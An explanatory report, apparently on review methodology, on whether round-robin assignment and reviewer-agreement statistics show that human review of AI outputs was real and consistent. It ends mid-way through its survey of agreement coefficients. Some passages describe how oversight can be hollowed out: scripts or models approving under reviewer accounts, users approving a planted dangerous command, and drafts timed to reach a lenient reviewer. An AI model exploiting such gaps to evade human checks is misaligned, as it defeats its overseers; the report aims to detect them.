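# Reviewer agreement and round-robin assignment as evidence of consistent human review of AI outputs

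## Review queues and the claims their records are used to support

Organisations that use AI systems to write emails, summarise documents or label images often have people check the results. The outputs usually wait in a review queue until a reviewer makes a decision on them. When there are too many for one person, managers divide them among several reviewers, commonly by round-robin assignment, in which each new output goes to the next reviewer in a fixed rotation. Some managers also use double review, in which two reviewers judge the same output separately, and count how often the two decisions match. Such matching is generally called inter-annotator agreement, after the annotators who label data for researchers and AI developers.

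An organisation may present an even rotation and a high agreement figure as evidence that its human review was consistent. How much this evidence proves depends on how the review queue works and what it stores. In a hypothetical example, a company's AI system drafts 1,000 replies to customers. Five reviewers, A to E, take the drafts in turn, and 200 of the drafts also go to a second reviewer.

### One reply in the queue

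Draft 417 is an AI system's reply to a customer who bought a kettle five weeks ago and wants to return it. The draft offers a full refund. The software adds it to the queue with the customer's message, and the rotation assigns it to reviewer B, who has already had draft 412 and will get 422. B opens the draft and clicks approve or reject, possibly without reading it. Approval sends the reply, and rejection returns the draft for rewriting. In both cases, the software logs the account (B), the draft number (417), the decision and the time (10:42). A reviewer account is the login under which the system stores a decision, whoever or whatever was operating it. A sign-off is an approval recorded under a reviewer account.

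Commercial products work in much the same way. Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, a guide for customer-service staff, describes an AI assistant that puts a suggested reply where the human agent would otherwise type. The agent can approve, edit or dismiss the suggestion, and an approved reply goes out under the agent's name. Managers can look up these approvals later because the ticket's event log now lists each approved suggestion and the agent who approved it (Zendesk, 2026).

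An agent's sign-off in Zendesk can cover content the agent never saw. The assistant may suggest a macro, a stock reply with actions attached, that includes a file. An agent who approves the macro sends the file to the customer without being able to preview it. Zendesk's log does separate some machine decisions from human ones. When an administrator has approved a type of action in advance, such as looking up a shipment, the assistant performs it without asking the agent, and the log does not attribute it to the agent.

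A record usually contains the reviewer's user account, the decision and the time, but some records contain less. Langfuse is a tool for evaluating AI applications, and its *Scores Data Model* lists the main fields of a stored score as a value, a source, an optional comment and identifiers for the item. The version that programs can read adds a timestamp and, optionally, the author's user ID. Datadog, a monitoring company, lets users download a queue as a spreadsheet. Its *Annotation Queues* lists columns for each reviewer's label, pass or fail mark and written reasoning, but not for the time of the decision.

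Records like these omit everything that happens between opening the item and clicking. A complete record may also represent very little work. In Langfuse's *Annotation Queues*, a reviewer can pick an option with a number key, then finish the item and move to the next with one more shortcut.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) kept unusually full records in Amazon A2I, a human-review service that it has since closed to new customers. AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data* lists the worker's ID, the times at which the worker accepted and submitted the task, and the seconds of active work in between. In a sample record, the worker accepts at 18:59:15, submits at 18:59:58 and has 40.5 active seconds. This is much better than a bare timestamp because it would reveal a four-second approval of a long letter. But someone looking at the record still can't tell whether the worker spent the forty seconds reading the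 text, checking it against anything, or looking at the screen while thinking about something else.

### Blocking queues and after-the-fact queues

The company uses a blocking queue, which holds every reply until somebody approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the sequence for developers who build AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as cancelling an order. When the run reaches a sensitive action, it records a request for approval instead of carrying the action out. The developer's application approves or rejects the request, and the same run resumes from where it stopped. If the reviewer is away, the application can store the paused state and resume the run later.

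In an after-the-fact queue, people review outputs that have already had their effect, so the review does not recall an email that the system has sent. LangChain, which makes tools for AI developers, offers queues of "runs", stored traces of what an AI system did. A developer adds runs by hand or sets a rule that adds them automatically. A reviewer can reserve a run, which stops others from adding feedback for a set time, then scores it against a written rubric and marks it complete. The run leaves the queue once the required number of reviewers have marked it complete. Developers use the scores to find patterns of failure, check automated evaluators and build test sets. Datadog lists the same uses for its own queues.

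Agreement statistics come from this second kind of queue because they require at least two decisions on the same item. A blocking queue normally stops at one, since the first approval releases the reply. Of the company's 1,000 drafts, 800 have a single decision and cannot be used to calculate agreement.

Agreement among staff scoring old replies does not establish how consistently reviewers approve live ones, because the two processes differ. A company might have some staff score a batch of last month's replies, find that they agree on 95% of them, and quote that figure as a property of its live approvals. But the scorers had a rubric and no customer waiting, while the approvers may have had sixty drafts to clear before going home. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Klaus Krippendorff, who devised one of the standard agreement coefficients, requires reliability data to come from repeating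 the same process that is being assessed.

The sample is also a problem, because after-the-fact queues are often filled by filters. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask for a random or nearly random sample of the material whose reliability is in question. LangChain's examples of what a rule might select include errors and low user scores, and a Datadog rule can select failed evaluations and pass on up to 5% of them. Reviewers might agree more on such replies than on ordinary ones because the faults are obvious, or less because the cases are hard. Without a random sample, nobody can tell whether the borrowed figure is too high or too low. A company that wants a figure for its live approvals should double-review a random sample of live drafts, with both reviewers deciding before the reply goes out.

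### Five claims that people rest on a record

When someone points to the log entry for draft 417 as proof of human review, the claim may be any of the following:

- The log contains a decision on the draft.
- A person made that decision, as opposed to a script or a model operating the account.
- The person examined the draft, along with whatever was needed to judge it.
- Reviewers decide alike, so that D would have done the same as B.
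- The decision was correct.

The entry establishes the first claim. Agreement on the 200 double-reviewed drafts is evidence of whether reviewers decide alike, but the claims about a person, an examination or a correct decision can be false even when agreement is perfect.

Review records can show complete agreement even when no person made the decisions. OpenAI's sample code for developers contains a loop that prints the name of each pending request and approves it without asking anyone. This is harmless in a demonstration, and OpenAI does state that "a person or policy" may make the decision. But if an engineer copied the loop into the company's system and ran it under the accounts of B and D, the two accounts would agree on every draft they share, even if neither reviewer had read any of them. Labels in the record may not reveal this. For example, Langfuse lets a program store a score with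 the source "ANNOTATION" so that a model's verdict is already filled in when a human reviewer comes to verify it. The label alone is therefore not evidence that a human checked the score.

Or suppose that B and D are at their desks and approve everything without reading it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on something close to this. Its programming tool Claude Code used to ask users by default for permission before running commands, and users approved 97% of the requests. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is little evidence that users weren't reading the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that an outside vendor ran for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only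 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Two testers picked at random from that group would have given the same answer about 77% of the time, nearly always because both approved. The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The same arithmetic puts agreement at roughly 72% for the early requests and 90% for the late ones, so agreement rose as the testers caught less. The vendor recorded approvals but did not measure attention, so some testers may have read the command and misjudged it. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, an approval in that setting was poor evidence that anyone had considered the command.

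Careful reading does not guarantee a correct decision either. Suppose the company cut its refund period from 60 days to 30 in the spring, and B and D both learned the job under the old rule. Each reads draft 417 closely, notes that five weeks is well inside 60 days, and approves it. They both examined the draft and they agree, but the customer gets a promise that company policy does not allow. Artstein and Poesio note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, that two witnesses to the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong about it.

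### Reliability, validity and independent judgment

In measurement theory, a procedure is reliable if it gives repeatable results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If the company's written instructions required reviewers to reject rude or ungrammatical drafts but did not cover factual accuracy, five conscientious reviewers could agree almost perfectly and still approve every polite, grammatical draft that contained false claims. Their decisions would reliably measure tone and grammar but would not be a valid check of accuracy.

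Krippendorff distinguishes three meanings of reliability. Stability is a reviewer's consistency over time, so that B makes the same decisions when given the same drafts again next month. Replicability is consistency across people, so that D, working separately from the same instructions, reaches B's decisions. Accuracy is a match with a trusted standard. He ranks replicability as stronger evidence than stability but weaker than accuracy. He still recommends it because trusted standards are rarely available for everything under review. Here, such a standard would require the company to already know the right decision on all 1,000 drafts.

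When B and D disagree about draft 417, Artstein and Poesio would conclude that at least one reviewer is wrong or that the instructions do not fit the case. Frequent disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt that the reviews are correct. Frequent agreement removes that reason for doubt, but the reviewers may still share a mistake.

Even the step from agreement to reliability needs a premise. The usual inference is that reviewers who reach the same results have understood the instructions in the same way, and will therefore go on reaching the same results. It fails if something else produced the match, such as D looking at B's answer. Judgment is independent, in the sense Krippendorff requires, when reviewers do not communicate about the task and work from identical written instructions and nothing else. Independent reviewers may still agree nearly all the time, because they are looking at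 the same drafts. What independence rules out is influence from one reviewer to another. (The formulas for chance-corrected coefficients, which subtract the agreement expected by luck, use a stricter statistical notion of independence to work out what luck would produce.)

Suppose that two reviewers each catch 80% of faulty drafts and that their misses are independent. They both catch the fault in 64% of these drafts and both miss it in 4%, so they agree on 68%. If the second reviewer instead copies the first, agreement rises to 100%, but the share of faulty drafts that both miss rises from 4% to 20%, because the second review no longer catches anything the first missed.

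Review software makes it quite easy for reviewers to copy one another, or at least to be influenced by one another. Weights & Biases, another maker of tools for AI developers, marks items that somebody has already reviewed, and the next reviewer can open the earlier annotation before adding a new one. Datadog lets reviewers discuss an item in a comments panel while they annotate it, and displays automated evaluation results alongside. LangChain has an optional setting that shows feedback already on a run, and another, off by default, that lets reviewers read each other's notes.

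These features make sense for a team that wants the best possible label on each item, since a colleague may know the refund policy, but they make the item unsuitable for measuring agreement. Krippendorff warns that agreement becomes deceptively high when reviewers discuss how to read the instructions or settle doubtful cases by consensus, and when they are recruited from among close acquaintances or given thorough but undocumented training. A team can get the best labels and still measure agreement if reviewers first decide separately, the system stores those decisions, and someone calculates agreement from them before the reviewers talk.

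In laboratory testing, "round robin" means almost the opposite of rotation. Every participating laboratory measures the same specimen, or identical samples of it, and the organisers compare the results. This is double review with more participants, and it is designed to produce agreement data. Under round-robin assignment, only B reviews draft 417, so there is no second decision to compare with B's.

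## Round-robin assignment and what reviewers' approval rates can show

The company needs only a fixed list of reviewers and a counter to run a round robin. The software gives drafts 1 to 5 to reviewers A to E in order, then starts again with A at draft 6. It divides the draft number by five and uses the remainder to choose the reviewer, with 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C, 4 for D and 0 for E. Draft 417 went to B because it leaves a remainder of 2. After 1,000 drafts, each reviewer has made 200 decisions.

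Round-robin assignment that sends each item to only one reviewer yields no agreement figure, however long it runs. Prodigy's *Task Routing*, a manual page for a data-labelling tool, warns users that without overlap "you won't be able to confirm annotator agreement". A company that cites such a rotation as evidence that its reviewers agreed has shown only how it divided the work.

### Other ways to divide the work

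Under manual choice, reviewers pick drafts from a list. If B takes the thank-you notes and leaves the refund disputes to D, D will probably reject more drafts than B, even if they would judge every draft alike. Footprint, which makes software for checking customers' identities, doesn't show reviewers the list. One reason, according to its *Human Agent Workflow*, is that people who can see what is waiting drift towards easy or familiar cases. Instead, a reviewer who asks for work gets the most urgent unassigned case and must finish or release it before asking for another. Reviewers can still claim some cases, such as follow-ups on a customer they have dealt with before.

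Load balancing sends the next draft to whoever has the fewest unfinished ones. This is sensible for a team with part-time staff, but it gives the most work to the fastest reviewer, who may be reading the least. If four reviewers spend two minutes on each draft and the fifth spends thirty seconds, the fifth will decide about half the drafts in a busy queue.

Random assignment chooses a reviewer by lot for each draft, so nothing about the draft can influence who receives it. However, the shares come out slightly uneven. With 1,000 drafts and five reviewers, each person will usually get between 175 and 225.

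### What current products offer

Several widely used review tools do not offer round-robin assignment, and those that do may not use it by default. Confident AI's *Create Queue Ingestion Task*, which covers rules for sending AI outputs to reviewers, lists single-reviewer, round-robin and random assignment. By default, a single reviewer gets everything. Future AGI's *Queue settings & limits* lists manual, round-robin and load-balanced assignment, but marks the last two "Coming soon", so customers can select only manual. An older Future AGI guide describes all three as available. An organisation that says it used round robin should therefore be able to show the setting and the resulting assignments, not just the product's feature list.

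Other products distribute work differently. In LangChain's queues, a manager can name reviewers instead of setting a number of reviewers, or require everyone in the workspace to review each item. Databricks' *Collect structured human feedback with review queues* describes staff selecting items by hand and sending them to a named person or a shared queue. Langfuse lets managers assign people to whole queues, but Marlies (2025) notes in *Annotation Queue Assignments* that this highlights the queue for them without restricting anyone else's access. Label Studio, a labelling tool made by HumanSignal, can distribute tasks automatically in numerical order, at random, or by model uncertainty, with the most uncertain items first.

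The usual default is one reviewer per output, as in Future AGI, Prodigy and, according to HumanSignal's *Project settings*, Label Studio. In Argilla, another labelling tool, the first submitted response completes a record and removes it from other reviewers' lists. Potato, an annotation tool, instead aims for three annotations per item by default and assigns items at random, according to its *Task Assignment*. Amazon's A2I service has no default, and customers must choose one, two or three workers, according to Amazon Web Services' *HumanLoopConfig*. A team that accepts the default in most of these tools will therefore have no data on reviewer agreement.

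### Adding double review to the rotation

The company wants second decisions on 200 of its 1,000 drafts. Because five reviewers take drafts in rotation, choosing every fifth draft (5, 10, 15 and so on) would select only E's drafts. Every comparison would then involve E, and the company would learn nothing about whether A agrees with B.

A better plan is to draw 40 drafts at random from each reviewer's 200 and split each set of 40 into four groups of ten. Each group gets a different offset, which is the number of places the software moves along the list to find the second reviewer. If A reviewed a draft first, an offset of 1 sends it to B and an offset of 3 sends it to D. Both reviewers decide separately before the reply goes out. Each cell in the table below shows the second reviewer for ten drafts.

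| Offset | A first | B first | C first | D first | E first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | E | A |
| 2 | C | D | E | A | B |
| 3 | D | E | A | B | C |
| 4 | E | A | B | C | D |

A and C both review 20 drafts, ten that A reviewed first (offset 2) and ten that C reviewed first (offset 3). Each of the other nine pairs also shares 20 drafts, with each reviewer going first on ten. Each reviewer makes 240 decisions, 200 in first reviews and 40 in second reviews.

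If the second reviewer were always the next in line, the company would use only the first row of the table. The 200 double reviews would cover only five pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E, E and A), with 40 drafts each. A would never share a draft with C or D. Neighbours could agree well even if reviewers further apart on the list disagreed more often. If A and B would differ on 5% of drafts, and B and C on a different 5%, A and C could differ on 10%.

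Twenty drafts are too few to judge any single pair. The company's reviewers reject about 6% of drafts, so each member of a pair can expect to reject only one or two of the twenty. The drafts are spread evenly so that every pair has the same weight in a figure calculated from all 200. If a manager wants to compare A with C in particular, that pair needs more shared drafts.

Label Studio and Prodigy both have settings that send a share of tasks to a second reviewer, but neither setting guarantees that every pair of reviewers will share the same number of tasks. In Label Studio, a manager can ask for two annotations per task on 20% of tasks. The equivalent setting in Prodigy is an average of 1.2 annotations per task. A reply in *Overlap between annotators for calculating inter-annotator agreement*, a forum thread started by tuomo_h, explains that this means some tasks go to one person and others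 to two. The company should therefore count how many tasks each pair shared after the reviews are done.

Prodigy also publishes sample code that chooses two annotators per item using the item's hash, a long identifying number. With five annotators, the code divides the hash by five and uses the remainder to pick the first person. It then removes that person from the list, divides the same hash by four, and uses the remainder to pick the second. Since five and four have no common factor, every combination of remainders is about equally likely, and all ten pairs should occur. Over 200 drafts, each pair would occur 20 times on average, with counts usually between about 12 and 28.

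Annotation counts are also worth checking, because the software may not assign tasks as configured. In another thread on the Prodigy forum, *Tasks left unannotated with multi-annotator setup*, a user reports giving 3,777 images to three annotators with an average overlap of 1.1. The user expected about 4,155 annotations, but all three annotators ran out of tasks after 3,205, so at least 572 images had no annotation. This is one user's experience with one configuration, but the overlap setting alone would not have revealed the problem.

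### Comparing approval rates

Rotation tends to give reviewers similar mixes of drafts, although it doesn't produce an agreement figure. If refund requests make up a tenth of the drafts, each reviewer should get about 20 of them. Differences in the drafts are then unlikely to explain large differences in approval rates, so managers can look for the cause among the reviewers.

Suppose that A, B, C, D and E each do 200 first reviews and reject 8, 7, 9, 6 and 30 of them. Together they reject 60 of 1,000, so if all five applied the same standard, we would expect each to reject about 12 and approve about 188. A chi-squared test checks whether the actual counts are further from these expected counts than chance would explain. It squares each count's difference from the expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. A's 8 rejections and 192 approvals contribute 16/12 plus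 16/188, or about 1.4.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Approved | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 192 | 1.4 |
| B | 7 | 193 | 2.2 |
| C | 9 | 191 | 0.8 |
| D | 6 | 194 | 3.2 |
| E | 30 | 170 | 28.7 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 36.3 |

The test has four degrees of freedom, since once the total and four reviewers' rejections are known, the fifth reviewer's follow. If all five had the same underlying rate, chi-squared would exceed 9.5 about one time in twenty and reach 36.3 about once in four million. Without E, the other four reviewers give a chi-squared of about 0.7 on three degrees of freedom, and luck alone would produce at least that much about seven times in eight. (Removing the most extreme reviewer after seeing the results makes the rest look a little more alike than they are, but 0.7 is nowhere near the threshold of 7.8.)

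So E is almost certainly doing something different or receiving different drafts, but the test does not show that E is wrong. E might be too strict about commas, or might be the only reviewer who knows that the refund period is now 30 days. To find out, someone has to read the thirty drafts E rejected and a sample of those the others approved.

The similar rates of the other four reviewers do not establish that they are equally strict. A rejected 8 of 200 drafts, or 4%, which is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. One of the four could be twice as strict as another without the test detecting the difference. Longer records would narrow the range, provided that the reviewers and the drafts did not change.

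### Judges and asylum officers

Researchers have made the same comparison among judges, since many cases come before only one judge. TRAC, an American research organisation that analyses government records, explains the reasoning in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*. Each court assigns asylum applications to its judges at random, much as a drug trial assigns patients to treatments, so judges who hear enough cases should receive an equivalent mix of applicants.

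Some of the differences are very large. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges over four and a half years. To make the cases more alike, they compared judges in the same court who were deciding claims from the same country. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. They also examined 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who decide applications at an earlier stage. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. Applicants from the same country can still have very different claims, but random assignment would rarely give one judge nearly all the strong ones.

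The US Social Security Administration (SSA) generally assigns appeals from people refused disability benefits to the judges in each office in turn, starting with the oldest request. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers the 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in the 2023 financial year. On average they allowed 57% of claims, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%.

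The national range overstates how much the judges themselves differ, because the rotation works within an office and caseloads differ between offices. An office in an area with heavy industry may see more physical injuries, which staff told the inspectors can be easier to prove. It is more useful to compare two judges in the same office, one of whom allowed 91% of claims and the other 21%. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, instead adjusted statistically for various characteristics of claimants, judges and offices. It estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points, depending on the judge.

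The inspectors examined the 12 judges with the highest approval rates and the 12 with the lowest, and did not conclude that they were making mistakes. For most of these judges, the agency's Appeals Council had upheld more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. That is some reassurance, though the council had reviewed as few as two decisions for one judge and no more than 159 for any of them. It also judged decisions by whether they had substantial evidence behind them and contained no legal error or abuse of discretion, so a refusal and an allowance might both pass on a borderline claim. The council's findings therefore fit both the inspectors' view that the judges were generally accurate and the claimant's complaint that the result depended on whose turn it was.

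Smaller differences can matter too, but detecting them requires a method that separates them from chance. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith modelled the variation in average prison sentences among judges with comparable caseloads. They estimated that the expected difference between two typical judges was about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, before federal sentencing guidelines took effect. The choice of measure also affects the result. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan studied felony cases in Cook County, Illinois, and found that judges differed significantly in how often they sent people to prison but not in sentence length. Similarly, the company's reviewers might approve equal shares of drafts but differ widely in how much they rewrite before approving.

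### Equal rates can hide disagreement

Suppose that A and C both review the same 200 drafts. Eight of these promise refunds that the company does not allow, and another eight are rude. A checks only the refunds and rejects the first eight, while C checks the tone and rejects the second eight. Both have a rejection rate of 4%, and a chi-squared test would find no difference between them, but they have rejected none of the same drafts. If each had instead reviewed a separate 200 drafts from the rotation, the record would not show this disagreement.

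Two reviewers' approval rates limit how often they could disagree. Let *p* be the share of drafts that the first reviewer would reject, *q* the share that the second would reject, and *r* the share that both would reject. They disagree when exactly one of them rejects a draft, which happens on *p* + *q* − 2*r* of the drafts. Since *r* cannot exceed the smaller of *p* and *q*, disagreement is at least the difference between *p* and *q*. When rejections are rare, *r* can be zero, so the maximum disagreement is *p* + *q*.

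In this example, A and C each rejected 4%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 8% of cases. D and E rejected 3% and 15%, so, leaving aside sampling error, they must disagree on between 12% and 18%. Unequal rates on similar caseloads can therefore prove that reviewers would disagree, but reviewers with equal rates might disagree too.

The same problem arises for judges. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, concluded that records in which a single judge decided each case support "objective, albeit limited, conclusions" about inconsistency. Extra structure in the data can help. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, used the fact that decisions pass through several stages to estimate that judges would disagree on at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods. On average, judges approved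 only 14% of appeals. By the formula above, two judges who each approved 14% could disagree on between 0% and 28% of appeals, so their approval rates alone would be weak evidence of how often they disagree.

The company does not need such elaborate methods, because it can simply have two people review the same draft.

### When the rotation stops being a fair comparison

Round-robin assignment is as good as random assignment only if the order of the drafts is unrelated to the order of the reviewers. Suppose the AI system produces replies in batches of five and sorts each batch by length. Reviewer A would then get the shortest draft in every batch and reviewer E the longest. Long replies have more room for mistakes, so E might reject 30 drafts while applying the same standard as everyone else. Each reviewer would still receive 200 drafts, so the counts would not reveal the problem. Before comparing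 approval rates, the company should check whether reviewers received similar mixtures of topics, lengths and languages.

Someone who controls when drafts enter the queue can also exploit a predictable order. If they know that D is lenient, they can hold back a doubtful reply until D is next. Shuffling the five reviewers afresh for every group of five drafts partly fixes this. Each reviewer still gets 200 drafts, but a pattern that repeats every five drafts no longer lines up with one person. Someone who has seen the first four assignments in a group can still work out the fifth, so the assignments should stay hidden until the drafts are in the queue. Fully random assignment avoids this weakness but makes workloads less even.

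Even a sound rotation can break down when reviewers skip tasks. In Label Studio, a manager chooses whether a skipped task returns to the same person later, goes to someone else or drops out of that person's queue. With one annotator per task, the last option marks the task as completed even though nobody has made a decision on it. Skipping also distorts the approval rates, because people do not skip at random.

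Suppose C would have rejected 9 of 200 drafts and D 6 of 200, but C passes six doubtful drafts to D, who rejects them all. C has now rejected 3 of 194 and D 12 of 206. Comparing just these two gives a chi-squared of about 5.1 on one degree of freedom, above the usual threshold of 3.8, even though neither reviewer's standard has changed. Grouping drafts by the reviewer first assigned to them, whoever made the final decision, solves this problem because C's original 200 then contain 9 rejections and D's contain 6. This requires a record of both the assigned reviewer and the one who decided. Confident AI exports the assigned person and the annotator in separate columns, which is useful as long as nobody overwrites the original assignment when passing an item on.

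Time limits cause a similar problem. A reviewer's reservation on an item expires after a set time, by default an hour in Future AGI and a day in Label Studio. HumanSignal warns that with a long limit, people who open task after task looking for easy ones can leave many locked. With a short limit, a second person may start on a draft while the first is still working, and both may submit. These accidental double reviews would be few, and mostly of drafts that took a long time and were probably difficult. The company should leave them out of the agreement sample because they don't represent the queue. Label Studio has a setting that rejects the extra submission.

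When C goes on holiday, the rotation continues with the other four people. C's 200 drafts will then come from different weeks than some of the others', and if the company updated its AI system in that time, C was reviewing a different model's work. The fairest comparison uses only the periods when everyone was present. Changes to the team can also cause duplicates. Prodigy's documentation warns that simple random routing may send the same item to more than one person if people join at any moment or the server restarts.

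Formal exceptions can have large effects as well. Under the Social Security Administration's *Assignment of Service Area Cases to Administrative Law Judges*, in force since July 2026, a case that the Appeals Council returns generally goes back to the judge who decided it. Judges whose decisions are returned more often will therefore have more returned cases in their workload. The company's queue would work the same way if each rewritten draft went to the reviewer who rejected it. E would get 30 rewritten drafts and D only 6, and since rewriting should have fixed many of the faults, E's approval rate would rise. The company should therefore count rewritten drafts separately.

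Finally, the denominator of the approval rate has to be defined the same way for every reviewer. The Social Security inspectors calculated each judge's allowance rate from decisions for and against the claimant, leaving out dismissals. One judge had 160 decisions and 113 dismissals, so the rate left out about two-fifths of that judge's closed cases. If the company lets reviewers mark a draft as "unclear", it should report each reviewer's number of "unclear" drafts beside their approval rate.

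### Hidden repeats and drift over time

Two reviewers may disagree because they have different standards, or because one or both would decide differently on another day. To tell these apart, the company can check each reviewer's consistency by mixing drafts they have already reviewed in with the new ones, without telling them. For example, B could be given 40 drafts from a month ago. The software must not send the repeated drafts, or customers could get the same reply twice.

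Review tools often make it awkward to give a reviewer the same item twice because they are designed to prevent duplicated work. Prodigy uses hashes to remove duplicates, and Label Studio does not count a second annotation by the same person towards the number required. Copying the draft under a new ID may get around this. Potato has a mode for repeat reviews, in which the people who saw a batch of items in the first round also receive the matching batch in the second.

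Suppose B repeats the earlier decision on 96% of drafts and D on 94%, but B and D match each other on only 90%. That is five points below their average self-agreement of 95%, and the difference reflects lasting differences between them. If B would reject a certain draft with probability *p* and D with probability *q*, B gives the same answer twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and D does so with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². They match each other with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Their average self-agreement minus this probability is (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only when B and D are equally likely to reject that draft. This assumes that the reviewers do not remember the draft. If they do, their self-agreement will be too high, so the repeats should be far apart and the drafts should not be memorable. With 40 repeats, each changed decision also moves the figure by 2.5 points,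 so a small difference may be due to chance.

Repeats are also useful for detecting drift, a gradual change in the standard that reviewers apply. If 40 of the 60 rejections occurred in the first 500 drafts and 20 in the last 500, chi-squared is about 7.1 on one degree of freedom, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drafts may have improved, or the reviewers may have become less careful, and we can't tell which from the approval rates alone. But if the reviewers now approve old drafts that they once rejected, better drafts cannot explain those approvals.

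An approval rate that is several years old may be a poor guide to how someone decides today, since there is some evidence that judges change. *Judicial Errors* found that the quality of judges' decisions improved with experience and declined with workload. In the Social Security figures, the number of judges who allowed more than 70% of claims fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2023. None of the outlying judges named in the inspectors' earlier reports were among the 24 most extreme in 2023; some had left, and others' rates had changed.

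The timing of the double reviews matters for the same reason. Label Studio has an option that shows annotators the tasks needing several annotations first. If the company turned it on, most of the 200 double reviews would come from the beginning of the work, when people were fresh and had just read the instructions. If the double reviews were spread across all 1,000 drafts, the company could see whether agreement changed later, but not whether all five reviewers had changed in the same way. If they all became more lenient at the same pace, their approval rates would remain equal and they might agree even more often. The company could detect this by keeping a set of drafts from the first week and mixing a few into each reviewer's queue every month.

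## Calculating agreement between reviewers

Once the company has two separate decisions on each of the 200 double-reviewed drafts, it can sort the drafts into four groups.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| First reviewer rejects | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The company could truthfully report agreement of 0.92, 0.91, 0.33 or 0.29 from the same four counts in this table. The measures differ in which drafts they include and in how much agreement they attribute to chance.

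### Percent agreement and agreement on rejections

Percent agreement is the number of drafts with matching decisions divided by the total number of drafts, here (180 + 4)/200, or 0.92. It is easy to understand, but nearly all of the matches here are approvals. If each reviewer had rejected 12 drafts at random, they would have agreed on about 177 of the 200.

Agreement specific to rejections leaves out the drafts that both reviewers approved. The table contains 24 rejections, 12 from each side. Both reviewers rejected four of the drafts, which accounts for 8 of the 24. Agreement on rejections is therefore 8/24, or 33%, so when one reviewer rejected a draft, the other also rejected it only a third of the time. The formula is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of drafts that both rejected, *b* is the number that only the first reviewer rejected, and *c* is the number that only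 the second rejected.

The same calculation for approvals gives 360/376, or 96%. If the company reviews drafts to stop bad replies, the 33% probably matters more, although it comes from only the 20 drafts that at least one person rejected.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Most chance-corrected coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

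The numerator is the agreement that reviewers achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative number means less agreement than expected by chance. Observed agreement is 0.92 throughout, so the result depends only on how chance agreement is defined.

**Cohen's kappa.** In this measure, proposed by Jacob Cohen in 1960, chance agreement is how often two particular reviewers' decisions would match if they stopped reading but kept rejecting drafts at their usual rates. The two reviewers can have different rates, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues note in *Beyond kappa* (1999). In our table both rates are 6%, so by chance the two would both approve 0.94 × 0.94 of the drafts and both reject 0.06 × 0.06, for a total of 0.887. The observed agreement is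 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or 0.29. Chance would produce about 177.4 matches, so the reviewers matched on 6.6 more drafts than chance, out of a possible 22.6.

**Fleiss' kappa** pools all 400 decisions, regardless of who made them. Chance agreement is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from the pool match, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. The pool holds 376 approvals and 24 rejections, so this probability is again 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, and the coefficient is again 0.29. Cohen's kappa gives the same result here only because the first and second reviewers happened to reject equally often.

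For two decisions per draft, this is the same as Scott's pi, from 1955. Joseph Fleiss extended it to larger groups in 1971 by counting the pairs of reviewers who agree. If all five reviewers judged a draft and four approved it, 6 of the 10 possible pairs would agree, giving it a score of 0.6. Observed agreement is the average of these scores. Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, although it generalises Scott's measure, not Cohen's. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for much later confusion, so a company that reports "kappa" should say which one it used.

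**Krippendorff's alpha.** This uses the same bag, but nobody puts the first slip back. It also counts disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Observed disagreement is 16/200, or 0.08. Two decisions drawn at random without replacement differ with probability 2 × 376 × 24/(400 × 399), or about 0.113. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.113, or 0.29. For data with only two options, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a shortcut: multiply the number of disagreements by one less than the number of decisions, divide by the product of the two options' totals, and subtract the result from 1. This gives 1 − (399 × 16)/(376 × 24), or 0.293, against 0.291 for Fleiss' kappa. The difference between alpha and kappa shrinks as the number of decisions grows, because removing one decision from a large set hardly changes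 the proportions of those left.

**Gwet's AC1.** *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) models chance agreement differently. It assumes that reviewers know the answer for most drafts and guess at random between the two possible decisions for the rest. A match is due to chance only if at least one reviewer guessed. A random guess matches the other reviewer's decision half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of drafts on which at least one reviewer guessed.

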